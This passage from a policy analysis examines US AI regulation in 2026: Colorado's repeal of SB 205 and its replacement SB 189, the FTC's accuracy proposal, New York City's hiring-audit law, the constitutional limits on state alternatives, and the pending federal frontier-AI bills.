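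### Colorado's law from passage to repeal

Colorado was the first state to try a broad preventive law. Governor Jared Polis signed SB 205 in May 2024 despite what he called "reservations", and the legislature failed to agree on amendments in its 2025 session, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Negotiations stalled again in a special session that summer, and legislators postponed the law's effective date from February 2026 to 30 June 2026.

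In his December 2025 executive order on state AI laws, Trump singled out Colorado, saying that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might "force AI models to produce false results", according to Colorado Politics' *Trump targets Colorado AI law with executive order* (2025). Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had already written to congressional leaders objecting to the threat of losing federal funds, though he conceded that the law had much room for improvement, according to KUNC's *Trump cites Colorado in new executive order* (2025).

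xAI sued over the law on 9 April 2026, the Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April, and three days later a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, as Scace recounts in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 189, on 1 May. It passed the House by 57 votes to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and Polis signed it on 14 May.

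Colorado's new AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's suit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It covers technology that materially influences decisions about jobs, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care and public services.

| Subject | SB 205 (2024, never in force) | SB 189 (from January 2027) |
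|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care | No separate duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
| Assessments | Deployers had to assess each system's impact every year | None required |
| Information for deployers | Included known risks of discrimination | Covers intended uses, types of training data, known limitations and instructions |
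| People affected | Notice, reasons, correction of data and an appeal | Notice, an explanation within 30 days of a bad outcome, correction of data and human review |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, who until 2030 must first allow 60 days to fix a problem that the company can fix |

Federal pressure only partly explains Colorado's retreat. Polis had spent two years urging legislators to revise the law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026), and businesses had complained about it from the start. The lawsuit and the June deadline probably explain how quickly the state acted. Other states have also given up on holding developers responsible for bias in their systems, in some cases after a governor's veto, according to the Associated Press article *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026).

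Colorado's law is now close to what critics of developer rules recommend. SB 189 creates no new right to sue, so anyone who suspects discrimination must sue under existing law. But it requires that they be told a computer was involved, which existing law usually does not, and it specifies how courts should divide fault between the developer and the deployer. Because SB 205 never took effect, nobody knows whether its preventive duties would have reduced discrimination or what they would have cost.

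### The FTC's proposal

The federal campaign against Colorado continued after repeal. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, proposed a policy statement on what it calls the suppression of accuracy in AI. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the FTC's theory that users expect an AI system to pursue their objectives as accurately as it can, so a company deceives them if it secretly steers the system toward another objective, such as correcting a historical injustice. Complying with a state law would not excuse the deception, and federal law might override a state law that required it.

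In its proposal, the FTC (2026) named Colorado's act as a law that "appears to coerce companies" into altering their models' output. The legislature had already repealed the ban on algorithmic discrimination, as Stateline's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) pointed out. The FTC also criticizes the revised law, SB 189, because it might make AI companies liable when customers' use of their products results in discrimination. But SB 189 only divides fault in suits under existing discrimination law, and Mobley is suing Workday on a similar basis without relying on Colorado's law. The FTC's objection therefore also applies to enforcing existing discrimination law, the alternative that critics of AI-specific laws prefer.

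The argument about accuracy is strongest when a model makes a factual prediction. A lender that secretly lowered its estimates of default risk for one group would be giving its staff false numbers. A ranking of job applicants, by contrast, depends on what the employer chose to measure. An employer that stops penalizing gaps in work history has changed its criteria without telling anyone a falsehood. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* accuses the FTC of treating any attempt to reduce bias as a loss of accuracy.

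Disclosure might resolve much of the conflict. The FTC accepts that a company can avoid liability by telling users truthfully what its model aims to do, though a sentence buried in the terms of service may not be enough. A vendor could state prominently that it tests its product for disparate impact and chooses the least discriminatory of the versions that work equally well. Arnold & Porter's lawyers think state safeguards against discrimination can arguably coexist with such disclosures, but find it unclear whether a general statement about complying with the law would satisfy the FTC. Until a court rules, a cautious vendor might decide that testing for bias is legally riskier than not testing. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other groups urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal.

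### New York City's audits

Lawsuits come after the harm, and rejected applicants seldom know that software scored them or how it scored others. Supporters of preventive rules therefore want companies to test their systems and publish the results. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor, post a summary online and notify candidates. The audit must report selection rates and ratios by race and sex, but the employer can keep using the tool whatever the ratios are.

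Few employers published audit reports or notices. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checks, Wright and colleagues counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. A later and longer search by Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies.

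These numbers do not prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges this for itself, so two companies with identical software can decide differently. Of 26 employers that replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell whether a company has no duty under the law or is ignoring one.

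Employers also had a reason to withhold bad results. A published ratio of 0.6 could be used as evidence in a disparate impact suit, whereas the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year. The published audits contained 386 ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. In related interviews, auditors said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it.

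Missing data can hide a problem even in an honest audit. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of the 100 women who stated their sex, for a ratio of 0.84. If another 20 women left the question blank and the tool rejected them all, the true rate for women is 42 of 120, or 0.35, and the ratio drops to 0.7. Gerchick and colleagues examined all 116 audits they could find and concluded that the ratios for many tools could fall below 0.8 after accounting for missing data.

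Enforcement was also weak. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints from the public. When state auditors made test complaints through the city's help line, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

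The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, it fully accepted 10 of the state's 13 recommendations but declined to set up a process to look for violations itself rather than wait for complaints.

The law did change some employers' behavior. One told the researchers it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that others had too. This may or may not have helped applicants, because human recruiters also discriminate and the law does not require anyone to audit them.

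New York's experience is good evidence against a testing duty that companies can excuse themselves from, but weaker evidence against testing in general. A legislature could require vendors, which know what their software does, to test it, and have companies file the results with a public agency. It could also protect a company that finds a problem through testing and promptly fixes it, because the threat of a lawsuit otherwise discourages tests that would reduce the need for lawsuits.

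Colorado's SB 189 avoids part of the problem by requiring employers to explain the technology's role directly to rejected applicants, so they don't have to search a website. But its duties apply only if the technology "materially influenced" the decision, and employers may again decide that theirs did not.

### Who pays for tests and lawsuits

Relying on lawsuits costs a company little until someone sues it, and puts more of the burden on applicants. Someone who wins a disparate impact case under Title VII can get back pay and a court order, but no compensation for distress and no punitive damages. If, hypothetically, a statistical expert costs $300,000 and an applicant lost $40,000 in pay, suing alone makes no sense, even though a winner can usually recover legal fees. Divided among 15,000 people, the same expert costs $20 each. Workday's motion to break up the age group could therefore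 decide whether most of these applicants have a practical remedy.

A single suit against a vendor can be very large. Workday says the proposed classes in the suit against it include millions of applicants, and that more than 11,500 organizations use its software. The risk of such a suit gives a large vendor a strong reason to test its products voluntarily, if it thinks applicants could find the evidence to sue. A small vendor has less reason to test because it has fewer assets to lose.

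Testing duties spread the cost more evenly, but the total depends heavily on who has to do the testing. If a vendor with 11,500 customers spent $1 million a year on tests, that would be about $87 per customer. If each customer instead bought a $20,000 audit, the total would be $230 million. These prices are also invented, and New York City lets employers reduce the expense by pooling data from the same tool. Still, the example counts against the common view that duties on deployers are lighter than duties on developers. Even if vendors did the testing, deployers would still need to do some checks, because each one configures the software for itself and attracts different applicants.

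Broad preventive laws cost the most, as the estimates for AB 1018 suggest, because they also apply to systems that never harmed anyone. SB 189 should cost much less because it requires explanations and records but not tests. A lender that rejects thousands of people a month will have to explain the software's part in each case, though it can probably automate most of the letters. Human review will cost more because an employee has to look at the file again.

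A large vendor's contract might require a small employer to pay for any discrimination claim, even one caused by the vendor's own design. SB 189 voids clauses that protect a party from the cost of its own discriminatory acts, according to Holland & Knight (2026). A vendor that designed a biased program will then have to pay its share of the damages, which gives it a reason to fix the program for every customer.

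## Which alternatives a state can adopt itself

A state can adopt several of these alternatives itself, such as requiring hospitals to encrypt their records, but only the federal government can decide which countries may buy Nvidia's chips. If California repealed SB 53 in favor of stricter export controls, it would give up a law it controls and depend on officials in Washington for the replacement.

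### Who has the power to act

| Measure | Who has authority | What a state can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Federal government | Almost nothing |
| Nuclear material for bombs | Federal government | Almost nothing |
| Radioactive sources | Federal government, and 41 states by agreement | License and inspect most holders |
| Chemical sites | Both | Require security plans, but not watchlist checks |
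| DNA synthesis screening | Both | Set rules for local suppliers and sales to residents |
| Checks on cloud customers | Both | Set rules for providers with a local connection |
| Cybersecurity duties | Both, with federal rules for some industries | Regulate hospitals, water utilities, local power lines and AI developers |
| Government purchasing | Each government for itself | Choose what its own agencies and universities buy |
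| Discrimination law | Both | Go further than federal law |

Courts can strike down even an indirect state policy on foreign trade. Massachusetts restricted its agencies' purchases from companies that did business in Burma. In Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council (2000), the Supreme Court struck down the law because it interfered with the sanctions Congress had chosen. A state that tried to punish chipmakers for their sales to China would face the same objection.

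States have more freedom to regulate radiation safety. The NRC regulates reactors and nuclear material in amounts that could sustain a chain reaction, while agreement states license most of the rest. Their programs must stay compatible with the NRC's. An agreement state might still be able to require its own sellers to confirm category 3 licenses with the regulator, a check whose absence GAO's investigators exploited. But a buyer with a forged license could then go to a seller in another state.

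Discrimination law gives states the most freedom. Title VII leaves state laws in place unless they require or permit something that it forbids. A state could therefore let people who win disparate impact cases recover compensation for distress, which Title VII does not provide in such cases.

States also have unusual freedom as buyers. The dormant Commerce Clause mostly does not apply when a state buys or sells in a market instead of regulating it, so in Reeves v. Stake (1980) the Supreme Court let South Dakota favor its own residents when it sold cement from a state-owned plant. California already uses its buying power in biology. Existing law requires the California State University, and asks the University of California, to develop guidance on buying synthetic DNA in ways that help prevent misuse, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

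This freedom has limits. In South-Central Timber v. Wunnicke (1984), Alaska required buyers of its timber to process it in Alaska before shipping it out. Four justices reasoned that a state acting as a seller could not control what buyers did with the timber afterwards. By similar logic, California could probably refuse to buy DNA from a supplier that did not screen the university's orders, but it would have more trouble defending a requirement that the supplier also screen every customer in Ohio.

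The president cannot adopt every missing federal measure alone either. Under the major questions doctrine, a federal agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress would have to pass new legislation before an agency could run a system for approving AI models. In the meantime, the White House has acted on its own by giving frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*. A later president could drop that policy, whereas only Illinois's legislature can repeal the audit requirement in its law.

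### Whether an unenacted federal law counts

The main Supreme Court cases on less burdensome alternatives do not settle whether a state must be able to adopt the alternative itself, because in each case the state or city could have done so. Madison could have sent inspectors to distant dairies, Maine could have inspected baitfish if a reliable method had existed, and Minnesota could have banned all nonreturnable milk containers.

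In Pike, Justice Stewart asked whether the local interest "could be promoted as well" in another way, and challengers can point out that he didn't specify who would have to act. They can also argue that the Constitution gave Congress power over interstate commerce so that one legislature could solve problems that 50 would handle badly. They could say that California has no good reason to burden the rest of the country if a national rule would protect Californians equally well.

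Ashcroft v. ACLU, a First Amendment case, gives challengers some help. One argument against treating filtering software as an alternative to the law was that Congress could not force parents to use it. The Supreme Court gave this argument little weight because Congress could encourage parents to use filters. A company might likewise propose that a state pay small DNA suppliers to adopt screening software, even if the state chose not to require it. But in Ashcroft, the government defending the law could promote the alternative itself, while California cannot set federal export policy by encouraging Congress.

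The arguments against counting an unenacted federal law are stronger. In Maine v. Taylor, the Court refused to treat a test that scientists might someday develop as an available alternative, and a bill that Congress might someday pass is no more available. If such bills counted, challengers could attack almost any state law, since Congress could nearly always write a uniform rule that disrupted trade less. State laws would then be vulnerable when Congress has not acted, which is when states have the most reason to act.

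Congress's power is more relevant to the burden side of the Pike test. In the Arizona train case, the Supreme Court thought train lengths needed a uniform national rule if they needed any rule. That reasoning did not depend on Congress having such a rule ready. A developer could make the same argument against a state that prescribed training methods, but it would have to prove that inconsistent rules caused real difficulty.

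Federal measures already in force can reduce the benefit that a state law adds. If federal screening of DNA orders already stopped most attempted attacks, a court could reasonably credit a state law only with the additional attacks it prevented. A federal screening bill still in committee would not reduce that benefit.

A state can also build on an existing federal program. In Dean Milk, Madison could have admitted milk from distant producers if the federal Public Health Service had verified their local ratings. A state could similarly require DNA suppliers to be on the federal list of approved suppliers once the government publishes it. The state would not need its own inspection system, but its residents would depend on the quality of the federal checks.

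A legislator, unlike a judge, can consider how likely Congress is to act. Suppose, for illustration, that a federal law would prevent 60 attacks and a state law 20. If Congress has a one in four chance of passing its law, waiting for it prevents 15 attacks on average, fewer than the state law would. The federal law is still the better policy, and the state should support it, but the state can also pass its own law with a clause that ends it when an adequate federal one takes effect.

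Waiting makes more sense if a state law would be hard to undo, or if companies already complying with it would lose interest in a national rule. The enacted frontier laws are easy to undo, because a company can stop publishing a framework more easily than it can rebuild a model. OpenAI's support for using the three states' approach as a national standard suggests that state action need not discourage federal action.

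### Rules on DNA sellers and cloud providers

The objections to state training rules also apply when a state adopts one of the alternatives. If a California DNA supplier raises its prices to pay for screening under AB 1864, a biotechnology company in Ohio may pay more because of a law its owners had no vote on. Frazier objects to the RAISE Act on the same democratic grounds.

AB 1864 would probably survive the Pike test. It treats local and outside suppliers alike, and a supplier outside California can screen orders from Californians without changing how it serves anyone else. It regulates what suppliers inside the state make there. In its favorable analysis, the California Senate Judiciary Committee did not consider whether a lighter measure would work as well.

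Different states' lists of dangerous sequences are not necessarily incompatible, even if, as a challenger could argue, suppliers will soon face many of them. If California requires a supplier to look for 1,000 sequences and New York requires 1,200, the supplier can look for all of them. State laws would conflict if one state required suppliers to share customers' records to detect split orders and another prohibited sharing them. The second state could fix this with an exception for security screening, but until it did, suppliers would have a much better case that they needed a national rule.

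A cloud rule is harder to confine to one state. SB 1047 would have applied to anyone who operated a large enough computing cluster. A provider in Virginia renting chips to a company in Texas might therefore have had to check that customer under California's rules. California could argue that a model trained on those chips might injure its residents, but by the same argument, every state could regulate every large data center.

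A state could improve its position by covering only clusters within its borders or customers based there. But it would lose much of the protection, because a customer could rent chips in another state over the internet. This trade-off is less severe for DNA, which the supplier has to ship to an address.

A state DNA screening law would be more likely to survive a court challenge than a law prescribing how AI models are trained, while a broad cloud computing rule might be only slightly more likely to survive than the training law. Neither has a clear legal advantage over a requirement to publish a safety framework, which a company can satisfy once for the whole country.

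### The bills before Congress

Congress could end these disputes by replacing the state laws or expressly allowing them. During 2026, its main proposals for frontier AI have moved from replacing state laws toward allowing them.

The Great American AI Act, a June House draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the barred subjects included training requirements, standards for evaluating models and conditions on release. A duty to publish a safety framework does not clearly fall under any of these. But the draft contained its own version of that duty, so a court might have concluded that Congress meant to replace the states' versions too.

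The draft would have left developers with many of their existing duties. Large developers would have had to write and follow risk plans and report serious incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would have received $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The draft also contained some measures that critics could call alternatives. It would have extended through 2035 a law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, and given more support to maintainers of important open-source software. Its only provision on the security of model weights called for a study.

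On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models separately as the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill borrows California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word and adds cyber weapons to the weapons it covers. It would require yearly audits, as Illinois does, and license independent organizations to assess the very largest developers. It is stricter than the state laws in that theft of model weights would be a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt.

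The bill would partly close the gap in coverage that Ball and Ramakrishnan identified. It defines a large developer as a company that, over three years, spent at least $1 billion on AI development and had more than $50 million in revenue. The main duties would therefore apply to many companies that spend heavily but earn little, though only if they also crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations. Officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, the most capable models could fall below it, and Congress would have to act to bring them back under the law.

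Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor, praised the bill for replacing a 50-state patchwork with uniform standards, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the bill's preemption was narrower than the June draft's and left states free to regulate deployment. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that state laws would lose their force immediately, while the market for independent assessments would take years to develop. Even the duty to publish a framework would not begin until a year after the bill became law, so developers could go a year without either the preempted state duties or the federal one replacing them.

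Congress could avoid that gap by delaying preemption until the federal duties began. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would not preempt stronger state laws at all, Hashim and colleagues report. Two new proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, would also leave those laws in force. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

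| Proposal | Would it displace state rules? | Alternatives among its main measures |
|---|---|---|
| June House draft | Yes, rules on model development, for three years | Sharing of cyber threat information; support for open-source software |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Yes, but more narrowly | Security of model weights, as part of developers' frameworks |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Not if the state law is stronger | None outside the AI companies |
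| MONITOR Act | Not if the state law is stronger | None outside the AI companies |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Not if the state law is stronger | Liability when a model harms third parties |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Yes, some of them | None outside the AI companies |

The newer bills would burden developers much more than SB 53 does. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow, so it could change training directly. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Perault and Ramaswamy prefer similar after-the-fact enforcement, but the draft would add this liability to advance controls rather than use it to replace them.

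Anthropic's draft, which Politico published on 16 October, would be lighter. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. If so, a state whose law was overridden would lose that law, and dangerous releases would also become harder to stop.

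None of these proposals would replace duties on developers with controls on DNA suppliers or chip buyers. Those controls are in separate bills, such as S. 3741 on DNA screening, which Congress could pass without deciding what to do about SB 53. A critic who wants the alternatives therefore does not need to bargain over preemption to get them, except perhaps to win votes.

Supporters of state laws want a federal floor, a minimum that states may exceed. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Senate leaders to set binding federal safety standards and preserve states' right to add their own. The Center for American Progress (2025) offers the Clean Air Act as a model, because it sets a national baseline and lets states adopt stronger protections.

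That example also shows that a floor is hardest to justify for products sold nationwide. The Clean Air Act generally lets states set stricter limits for factories, but not for new cars. Only California may seek permission to set its own car standards, which other states may then copy, so carmakers face at most two sets of rules. An AI model sold in every state is more like a car than a factory, so Congress could use the same arrangement for rules that change how models are trained and still let every state require disclosure.

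Like the DNA screening bills, these proposals will almost certainly have to start again in the next Congress, where Democrats will have more power. Even if the SAFE AI Act then passed quickly, most of its measures would not begin for another 18 months.
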